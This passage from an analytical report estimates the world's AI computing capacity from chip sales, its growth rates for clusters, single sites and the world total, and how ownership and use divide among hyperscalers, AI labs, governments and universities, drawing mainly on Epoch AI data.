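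The evidence for other makers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and press reports, and the chips' price from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Epoch AI uses revenue for AMD, as it does for Nvidia, and combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips for Huawei.

Two revisions show how much these estimates can change. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google switched to newer TPUs, which raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent but the estimated number of chips by only 5 percent. In March it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, based on figures Amazon disclosed. In the January table, Epoch AI had been "relatively confident" that the number was above 2 million.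 The cut removed only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or around 4 percent of the world total, because a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed.

### The world total

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips sold had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May its estimate was about 20 million. Much of the increase came from adding sales from late 2025, because the January data for Nvidia and Google ran only to about October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives 20 million as the total sold by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation if chips take three months to install.

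Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia's shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for all the makers included. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would have sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, for a rough updated total of 42 million at the end of September.

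A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Subtracting the last quarter's sales from the total at the end of 2025 leaves about 15.5 million for September 2025. Multiplying that by 2.6 gives about 40 million. The two results share most of their data, so their agreement shows only that the published figures are consistent.

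Google's sales also fit the extrapolation. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That would be 22 percent of the extrapolated sales for that quarter, the same share as in late 2025.

The best current estimate is therefore about 40 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, which would give a range of 27 million to 60 million for the total. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and have narrower intervals, and because errors for different makers partly cancel. However, the total is an extrapolation, which adds some uncertainty.

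### Idle, retired and untraceable chips

A chipmaker's revenue doesn't show where its chips went. Epoch AI separately estimates how many chips the largest companies own, but it has to group the rest under "Other" and has no comprehensive breakdown of that category.

The number of idle chips is more disputed. Sales totals include chips in warehouses as well as those in working servers. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, claims that warehouses hold more than $200 billion of GPUs. At $43,000 each, that would be about 4.7 million B300s, or nearly 12 million H100-equivalents. The extrapolation above implies that a one-quarter delay would leave about 9 million H100-equivalents uninstalled at the end of September. So Zitron's claim is less extreme than it sounds, although it covers only GPUs, while the 9 million includes TPUs and other chips. Sales figures and satellite images are not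 good enough to establish how long installation takes. If the delay is closer to two quarters than one, the world's working capacity is considerably smaller than Epoch AI assumes.

Retired chips matter much less for now. Epoch AI never subtracts them, but the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in its table. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by 8 percent. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows.

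The explorer also excludes gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and treats sales of Nvidia's less powerful L40 as zero. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, when Nvidia's computing revenue was about $39 billion, so omitting the L40 probably makes little difference.

### Commercial trackers

Several firms sell similar estimates. SemiAnalysis tracks individual data centers and chip prices, while the market research firms Omdia and IDC are better known for figures on shipments and spending. These firms may well have better information than Epoch AI, since they have industry contacts and paying customers. But outsiders can seldom see how the firms reached their estimates, so it is hard to tell why two estimates disagree.

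Epoch AI, for example, expected Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana to be the first AI campus to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*, an article on the largest AI campuses. The article describes Epoch AI's threshold as IT power, but Epoch AI's documentation shows that its launch forecast used facility power, which is larger. Without knowing which measure SemiAnalysis used, readers can't tell whether the firms disagree about the construction schedule or are measuring different things.

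Earlier attempts to count chips ran into the same difficulty. The LessWrong post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* found conflicting figures for Nvidia's H100 production and could not explain the gap. It used the higher figure because the lower one, 1.5 million to 2 million, did not fit Nvidia's revenue. Published revenue is valuable because it limits how wrong an estimate can be, even when nobody can inspect the estimate.

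The public and commercial figures are not independent of each other either. Epoch AI's model uses GB200 rack prices from both SemiAnalysis and HSBC, with SemiAnalysis's price 23 to 35 percent higher. If SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI arrive at similar numbers of Nvidia chips, it may be partly because they started from the same prices.

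## How fast is computing capacity growing?

From 2019 to early 2025, the speed of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year. The largest single site has probably grown faster since then, at roughly threefold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025, but only 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026.

Researchers publish some of these rates as yearly factors and others as doubling times. A doubling time of d months equals growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is 3.3 for 7 months, 2.5 for 9 months and 2.3 for 10 months. A doubling time rounded to 7 months could mean a yearly factor anywhere from 3.0 to 3.6.

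Pilz and colleagues fitted the growth rates for clusters to data on 57 systems that entered the world's top ten. The figures for sites and for the world come from Epoch AI's databases.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading AI clusters** | | | | |
| Speed at 16 bits | Jan. 2019 to Mar. 2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | same | 1.6 times | 18 months | 1.5 to 1.8 |
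| Speed per chip | same | 1.6 times | 18 months | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | same | 2.0 times | 12 months | – |
| Hardware cost | same | 1.9 times | 13 months | – |
| Speed per watt | same | 1.34 times | 28 months | – |
| **Largest single site** | | | | |
| Computing capacity at 8 bits | Aug. 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 2.3 to 5.1 (simulated) |
| IT power | mid-2024 to Sept. 2026 | 2.3 times | 10 months | – |
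| **World, at 8 bits** | | | | |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 2.7 to 4.1 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months | – |
| Total capacity | year to Sept. 2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months | – |

### How the factors multiply

If the number of chips in a cluster and the speed of each chip both grow 1.6-fold in a year, the cluster's peak speed grows 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56-fold, which matches the measured 2.5-fold growth to within rounding. Pilz and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the slopes for chip count and chip speed should add up exactly to the slope for peak speed if every fit uses the same machines.

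Growth in speed can also be split into growth in power and growth in efficiency. Speed equals power in watts times speed per watt, so their growth rates must multiply to the growth rate of speed. The published figures give 2.0 × 1.34 = 2.68, which is slightly too high, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. But a section heading in the paper gives the doubling time for power as 13 months instead of 12, which is growth of 1.9 times a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 = 2.55. Power therefore probably grew closer to 1.9 times a year than 2.0.

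Power use grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in speed. Efficiency accounts for about one-third. Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all the efficiency gain to better chips and little to more efficient buildings.

Dividing the growth in speed (2.5-fold a year) by the growth in hardware cost (1.9-fold) shows that speed per dollar of hardware rose about 1.3-fold a year. The same method shows that power per chip and cost per chip each rose about 1.2-fold a year. Owners were also buying more chips each year, and the chips were getting faster.

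Speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, faster than the trend for AI chips in general, which Pilz and colleagues put at 1.38-fold a year at 16 bits (90 percent interval 1.28 to 1.48). They think this is because leading clusters use the best chips available, not average ones. The short period may also have contributed, because it includes two large jumps between chip generations. Nvidia's V100 made up more than 90 percent of the performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

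Epoch AI illustrates the combined growth with the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in about two weeks in 2020. The same training run would take less than two hours on Colossus.

### Summit and the choice of starting year

The speed of the world's fastest AI machine grew more slowly than the 2.5-fold annual rate. Summit led in January 2019 with the 16-bit speed of about 3,500 H100s, and Colossus led in March 2025 with the speed of 200,000 H100s. That is a 57-fold increase in 6.2 years, or 1.9 times a year. Growth of 2.5 times a year would have produced a 285-fold increase.

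The two rates differ because the regression doesn't include Summit, which entered service in 2018. Pilz and colleagues left out machines from before 2019 because they had too little data from that period. A new machine in 2019 was included if it was faster than the machine in tenth place, so it could be slower than Summit. If Colossus lay exactly on the fitted line, the line would start in January 2019 at the speed of about 700 H100s, a fifth of Summit's speed.

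Summit was one of several machines from 2017 and 2018 that Pilz and colleagues found to be far above the later trend. They could not tell whether these were the largest AI machines until 2021 or whether their dataset is missing larger ones from the years between. Starting the trend line just after these machines makes it steeper, because including them would raise its left end.

The measured growth rate depends on the starting machine, even when the end point stays the same. 16-bit speed grew 2.6-fold a year from Frontier in June 2022, which had the speed of 14,566 H100s, to Colossus in March 2025. The starting point affects growth in the number of chips even more. China's Tianhe-2 had 48,000 accelerators in 2013, more than Summit, though by 2019 it was too slow for the top ten. Measured from Tianhe-2, the record number of chips in one machine grew only about 1.13-fold a year.

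Starting in 2019 is defensible if the aim is to measure how quickly AI developers expanded. Governments built the early machines mainly for science, and few people used them for large AI training runs. In scientific computing, speeds on the TOP500 grew 1.45-fold a year by one estimate. But the published interval of 2.4 to 2.7 reflects only how closely the 57 machines follow the trend line, not the choice of starting year, which changes the result by much more.

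Examples can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* illustrates the growth in cost with Frontier, at a reported $200 million in June 2022, and Colossus, at more than $7 billion three years later. Those figures imply that cost grew 3.3 times a year, far above the fitted rate of 1.9. The $200 million is probably an error, since Frontier's cost is reported elsewhere as $600 million. Using $600 million lowers the rate to about 2.3.

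### Records for a single site

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the record for the largest AI data center was rising. It started from August 2024, when the investment boom that followed ChatGPT began to produce finished data centers, and kept only the sites that set a new record. Its data table lists these:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aug. 11, 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
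| Sept. 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| Feb. 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 23, 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Oct. 14, 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| Dec. 23, 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| Feb. 27, 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| Mar. 23, 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Epoch AI's text mentions ten past records and the table has nine, but a regression on those nine gives the same growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

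Nine points from five sites are very few for estimating a trend, and removing the two records from 2024 lowers the rate to 2.8. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and its date to be within three months. Several of these records beat the previous one by less than a factor of 1.3, so some of the sites may never have been the largest.

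Epoch AI tested the effect of these errors with 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly changed the capacities and dates, identified the new record holders and refitted the line. The middle 90 percent of the estimated growth rates ran from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. It does not account for large sites missing from the database.

Epoch AI later revised its estimates enough to change the list. In May it had put Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents, but by late November Prometheus was no longer among its five largest sites by computing capacity, and the fifth had 637,000. Epoch AI must therefore have lowered its estimate for Prometheus. Without the two Prometheus records, but with Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 in mid-June, the growth rate rises to 3.7. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 to 1,246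 MW, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is close to what the June trend would predict for early December.

Another weakness of a fit to record-setting events is that it gets no new data while a record stands. Summit kept its lead for about two and a half years after January 2019, and a list of records has no entries for that period. A slowdown would lower the fitted rate only once the next record arrived.

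Power grew more slowly than computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity by this figure suggests that capacity per watt improved about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.34 for the earlier clusters. The comparison is rough because different sites can hold the two records. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that New Carlisle had the most IT power in early November. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity at that time.

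### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI announced that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The regression behind this figure used the capacity of chips sold in each quarter, not the total. The two would have grown at the same rate if sales had always grown at a steady rate, but sales growth has varied.

Nvidia's AI chip sales barely grew during 2022. According to Epoch AI's table, they were equivalent to about 71,000 H100s in the second quarter and 77,000 in the fourth. ChatGPT came out that November, and a year later quarterly sales had reached about 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as much. An older Epoch AI series that begins in 2019 shows the total capacity of Nvidia's chips growing 2.3-fold a year, which also suggests that growth was slower before the boom.

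The growth rate of 3.3 is also biased slightly upward, because the data cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024 and then add AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the added makers accounted for less than 10 percent of production in early 2024. But in its own table, they account for 25 percent of the computing capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. If their share had been similar in 2022 and 2023, the true growth rate would be about 3.0.

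In a more recent analysis from October 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Sales growth may have slowed further within this period, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that this may just be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

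The total has slowed down later than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI capacity tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. With about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the arithmetic is roughly:

- Capacity at the end of 2024: 16 million ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 million
- Installed during 2025: 16 million − 5.3 million ≈ 10.7 million
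- Installed during 2024: 10.7 million ÷ 2.7 ≈ 4.0 million
- Capacity at the end of 2023: 5.3 million − 4.0 million ≈ 1.3 million

Total capacity grew about fourfold in 2024, though that figure is somewhat too high because the starting total leaves out chips sold before 2022. In 2025, total capacity grew faster than new installations because the stock from before the boom was so small. By late 2026 this effect had mostly worn off, and total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, nearly the same rate as sales.

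Part of the growth in sales comes from each dollar buying more computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity bought per dollar, after inflation, has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If that rate also applies to the period since 2024, real spending on chips grew about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). A dollar bought little more capacity in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023, but about twice as much once Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up most of the spending.

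### Why the rates differ

The two world growth rates, 3.3 and 2.5, differ mostly because only the first includes the surge of 2023. Some of the remaining difference comes from makers missing from the early data. The older rate of 3.3 is still a fair description of 2022 to 2025, but it is too high for current growth.

Numerical precision has very little effect on growth estimates, because the H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips gain about equally from a switch to 8 bits. It matters only for comparisons with older chips such as Summit's. Using 8-bit speed for Colossus but not for Summit doubles the growth between them to 114-fold, but raises the yearly growth factor only from 1.9 to 2.2. A completely different measure can have a much larger effect. Li, for example, found 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity.

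The record for a single site seems to have grown faster than the earlier clusters did, which is harder to explain. The simulated range of 2.3 to 5.1 includes 2.5, so errors in a few estimates could explain the whole gap. The method also changed, from a regression on top-ten newcomers to one on record holders only. Judging by the growth of 1.9 from Summit to Colossus, that change alone should have lowered the rate. A site can also contain several clusters, which could raise the later figures, although Colossus is a single campus in both datasets.

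Comparing only the leading machines removes some of these problems. They grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from Summit to Colossus, and by about 3.0 a year from Colossus in February 2025 to Colossus 2 in December 2026. If the size of Colossus 2 is off by a factor of 1.3, the second rate would be 2.7 or 3.6, still well above the first, so growth has probably sped up since 2019. A speedup after 2022 is much less certain, because the rate from Frontier to Colossus was already 2.6.

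The largest site's capacity has grown at about the same rate as the world total in recent years. Colossus had nearly 4 percent of the world's working AI capacity in early 2025. If chips take three months to install, Colossus 2 has about the same share now.

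## How is ownership divided among companies, governments and universities?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. In March 2025 they had about 80 percent of the performance in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, up from about 40 percent in 2019. Based on chip sales, five American companies held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Governments and universities still own most of the fastest machines on the TOP500, but that list includes few of the largest company clusters.

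### The shift from public to private owners

Pilz and colleagues sort clusters into three classes by owner. A cluster is private if a company owns it, and public if the owner is a government body or a university. A cluster is public/private if it has owners from both sectors, or if it is a private project that got more than 25 percent of its funding from a government.

The funding rule works in only one direction, so a public machine that a company helped pay for stays public unless the company is also an owner. The definitions don't mention state-owned companies such as China Telecom, which could arguably be classed as either public or private. The mixed class is small, at roughly 5 percent of performance in 2025.

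The table compares the two main classes. The last row gives the growth rates Epoch AI fitted to each sector's total capacity. The row above it covers only each sector's leading systems.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 16-bit performance, 2019 | just under 40% | about 60% |
| Share of 16-bit performance, March 2025 | about 80% | about 15% |
| Growth of leading systems per year (90% interval) | 2.7 times (2.5 to 2.9) | 1.9 times (1.6 to 2.2) |
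| Growth of total capacity per year | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |

If the leading private and public systems had the same underlying growth rate, a difference this large would appear by chance only about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022). At these rates, the private systems' relative lead grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so it doubles about every two years.

The shares and the growth rates roughly agree. The ratio of private to public performance rose from about 0.67 to 5.3 in a little over six years, which is an eightfold increase, or 1.4 times a year. Dividing the growth rates of the two totals gives 1.5, and rounding explains most of the difference. Public capacity also grew 1.8 times a year, or nearly fortyfold over the period, but private capacity grew more than ten times as much.

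Using each chip's fastest precision instead of 16 bits raises the private share in 2025 to about 85 percent. The true share is probably higher, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

El Capitan, the largest public machine in the dataset, had 22 percent of the 16-bit performance of xAI's Colossus. The 64-bit share is similar, since El Capitan's HPL speed of 1.809 exaflop/s is 23 percent of the 7.7 exaflop/s that Colossus might reach, by the rough estimate given earlier. The gap has since become much wider, with El Capitan equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 3 percent of Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2.

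Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to money. As AI became commercially valuable, companies could justify systems like Colossus, whose hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each. El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's speed for about 9 percent of the cost, although part of that advantage arises because El Capitan's price is reported and Colossus's is estimated. Governments also tend to build a few large machines for research, whereas a big technology company may build dozens of clusters to serve millions of users as well as train models.

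### Governments and universities on the TOP500

The public class in this dataset combines governments and universities. The TOP500 has separate labels, including research, academic, government and industry. The table groups the 19 fastest machines of June 2026 by the labels in Meuer and colleagues' list.

| Label | Machines | HPL speed (exaflop/s) | Share of the 19 machines' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
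| Research | 11 | 9.16 | 78% |
| Industry | 4 | 1.77 | 15% |
| Academic | 2 | 0.46 | 4% |
| Others | 2 | 0.36 | 3% |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These machines make up 63 percent of the 18.73 exaflop/s that TOP500 reports for the whole list. Even if every smaller machine belonged to industry, research machines would have 49 percent of the list's total speed and industry would have 47 percent. These shares can't have changed much in the November list, since TOP500 reported the same top ten and only 27 new machines.

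The labels don't reliably show who owns a machine. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Tuolumne all belong to US Department of Energy laboratories but are labelled "research", which is why the government row is empty. Three European machines share a public sponsor, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, but LUMI and MareNostrum 5 are labelled "research" while Leonardo is labelled "academic". The two machines labelled "others" belong to Nebius and Core42, both commercial cloud companies.

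When the machines are regrouped by type of owner, companies have six of the 19 and 18 percent of their combined speed, while public institutions have the other 13 and 82 percent of the speed. This is almost the reverse of the split among AI clusters, mainly because so few AI companies submit results. Three of the four machines labeled "industry" belong to oil companies (two to Eni and one to ExxonMobil), and the fourth is Microsoft's Eagle.

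Only one of the 19 machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has a university as its listed site. Its speed is 0.217 exaflop/s, less than 2 percent of the group's total. This share understates the role of universities, because they use many of the other machines and some national centers have close ties to them. The public machines at the top of the list are mostly at national laboratories and national computing centers.

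Companies have a larger share when each machine counts equally. Buntz (2024), in *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts*, puts industry at 48.6 percent of the machines on the November 2024 list, research at 36.5 percent, government at 7.1 percent and vendors at 5.4 percent. These percentages may leave out academic machines, which would make all the other shares too high. Buntz gives no academic category, and 36.5 and 7.1 percent cannot be exact shares of a 500-machine list, where each machine is 0.2 percent. Industry was probably still the largest group by number, but most of its machines must be fairly small, since so few reach the top of the list.

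### Who owns the chips

Chip sales data cover private ownership more completely because they include chips in clusters that nobody has announced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the estimated total sales described earlier among the chips' buyers.

Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns all Google TPUs to Google, all Amazon Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei Ascend chips to Chinese customers. It assigns most AMD chips to Meta and Microsoft, based on analysts' estimates for 2024. It estimates xAI's share from the capacity of the company's data centers.

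Nvidia's other customers take more work:

1. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI assumes that this includes chips they buy through server manufacturers.
2. Analysts' estimates divide that half among individual companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21 percent.
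3. Epoch AI compares the results with each company's capital spending and adjusts them. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, which seems implausible during an AI boom. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent.
4. The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. The largest customers pay less per chip, so they get slightly more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

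For 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 13, Amazon and Google 9 each, and Oracle 7 to 8. The total for the five companies is better established than the individual shares, because Nvidia's disclosures constrain the total. Evidence on individual companies can conflict. For example, Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but Omdia later estimated it had bought 224,000.

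Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their share of all chips is higher than their share of Nvidia's revenue partly because Google and Amazon keep their own chips. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI showed the share rising from about 60 percent to about two-thirds. The revision moved both figures by several points, so the rise is better supported than the exact level.

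Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Its own chips, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of these (90 percent interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google's lead therefore depends on how well H100-equivalents compare different chip designs. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed matters most.

Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, and xAI had about 3 percent. Everyone else owned roughly a fifth of the world's capacity. The most important of these other owners are probably "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. There are dozens of them, and the largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data center capacity, according to Epoch AI. The remaining fifth also includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing investments supported by governments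 outside the United States.

Public laboratories and universities outside China are also included in this fifth, so they can't own more than about 20 percent of the chips sold since 2022, and they probably own much less. This supports the main finding of Pilz and colleagues with data that don't depend on announcements, although the data can't be used to calculate a precise public share.

Ownership may become a little less concentrated. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly than its sales to other customers. Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs directly to companies other than Google, such as Anthropic, so Epoch AI will no longer be able to count every TPU as Google's.

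Legal ownership can be more complicated than these figures show. Outside investors or a data center developer may own part of a cluster that Epoch AI assigns to a technology company, as at some of xAI's sites. When an AI developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company that provides them.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether or not they owned it.

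| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Own data centers |

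OpenAI owned almost none of these chips but probably used slightly more capacity than Google DeepMind, even though Google owned more than anyone else. DeepMind's estimated use was about a third of what Google owned. The interval around that estimate is wide because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 31 percent of all the capacity sold by then, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimated were in operation. Most AI chips were therefore probably used for something other than developing and running these five laboratories' models, as Epoch AI also concluded in May 2026.

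Epoch AI produces the estimates with Monte Carlo models, which pick a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculate the result, and repeat this many times. The middle result is the published estimate, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. The method makes the uncertainty explicit, but Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges that the ranges involve "some guesswork".

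OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the model converts the last figure into chips:

- The model allows for rounding and reporting errors, and for a 10 percent chance that OpenAI meant facility power instead of IT power. The median is then 1,950 MW of IT power.
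- With its share of server and network power, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s, or 478 GB200s with the capacity of about 1,210 H100s.
- The model assumes that OpenAI's chips match Nvidia's sales in each year, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. That mix works out to about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt.
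- 1,950 MW × 890 ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate of its computing capacity from power use. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and dividing its spending rate at the end of the year by the going rental price gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. By the power method, OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold over the two years, including about 4.5-fold in 2025. Using the spending estimate for 2024 would reduce the 2025 growth to about 3.4-fold.

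The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from an OpenAI memo describing its competitor to investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Applying the spending ratio to OpenAI's capacity would give about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

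Data from Amazon's sites suggest that 730,000 is too low. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a Mississippi site Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000. Anthropic rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs as well. Anthropic's spending may have been low because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper, or because much of the capacity arrived late in the year.

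The totals also depend on whether they include chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI excludes the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by as much as 25 percent. The estimate for Anthropic includes the chips on which cloud companies run its models, about 10 percent of its total, because Anthropic pays for them.

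OpenAI and Anthropic probably rent mainly because of cost. At $43,000 per B300, the price used earlier, chips with Anthropic's capacity would cost about $20 billion, compared with its 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion. Other chips might cost less, but Anthropic would also have to pay for servers, buildings and power connections. Cloud companies already have these, and a long-term rental contract spreads the cost over several years. Both developers are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

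xAI has gone the other way. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. SpaceX now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the owner of the largest AI data center has become a supplier to its competitors.

### What universities can use

Universities can rent chips from the same cloud companies. This works well for small experiments, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can be too expensive for academics. The price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell to a little over $2 per hour in 2024. At $2, renting 100 chips for a month costs $144,000, which a research grant might cover, while renting 3,000 costs $4.3 million.

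National machines are the main alternative. The table gives the sizes of four that public institutions run. Each chip count is calculated from the machine's core count, as described earlier for Eagle. All four machines use Nvidia Hopper chips, each equivalent to about one H100.

| Machine | Operator | HPL speed (exaflop/s) | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich research center, Germany | 1.000 | 23,536 |
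| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 0.435 | 10,400 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | University of Bristol, UK | 0.217 | 5,040 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST, Japan | 0.145 | 3,328 |

The four listed systems together have about 42,000 chips, or 2.4 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The full machines may be somewhat larger, because operators sometimes run the HPL benchmark on only part of a system.

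Isambard-AI is the flagship of the British government's AI Research Resource, according to News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World's Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems*. *HPE takes six of top 10 spots in supercomputer ranking* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Alps supports a Swiss national AI program with more than 1,200 researchers. If the researchers divided the machine equally, each would get fewer than nine chips. In practice, projects take turns and Alps has other users too, but sharing means that a large national machine doesn't necessarily give any one group much computing capacity.

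The European Union and its partner countries share machines through EuroHPC. All of EuroHPC's operational supercomputers were on the June 2026 TOP500, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 have a combined HPL speed of 1.80 exaflop/s, almost exactly the same as El Capitan alone.

Governments and companies also build machines together. A likely example is NIPA-CL1, a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips that ranked 20th in June 2026 with 0.137 exaflop/s. Its name matches the initials of South Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a government body, and its entry links to the company NHN Cloud.

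Much larger joint projects were at the planning stage in 2025. Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which it no longer maintains, classifies these three as public/private:

| Project | Planned size | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1,000 MW, about 500,000 chips | 2028 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 1,000 MW | 2029 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, phase 2 | 500 MW | 2030 |

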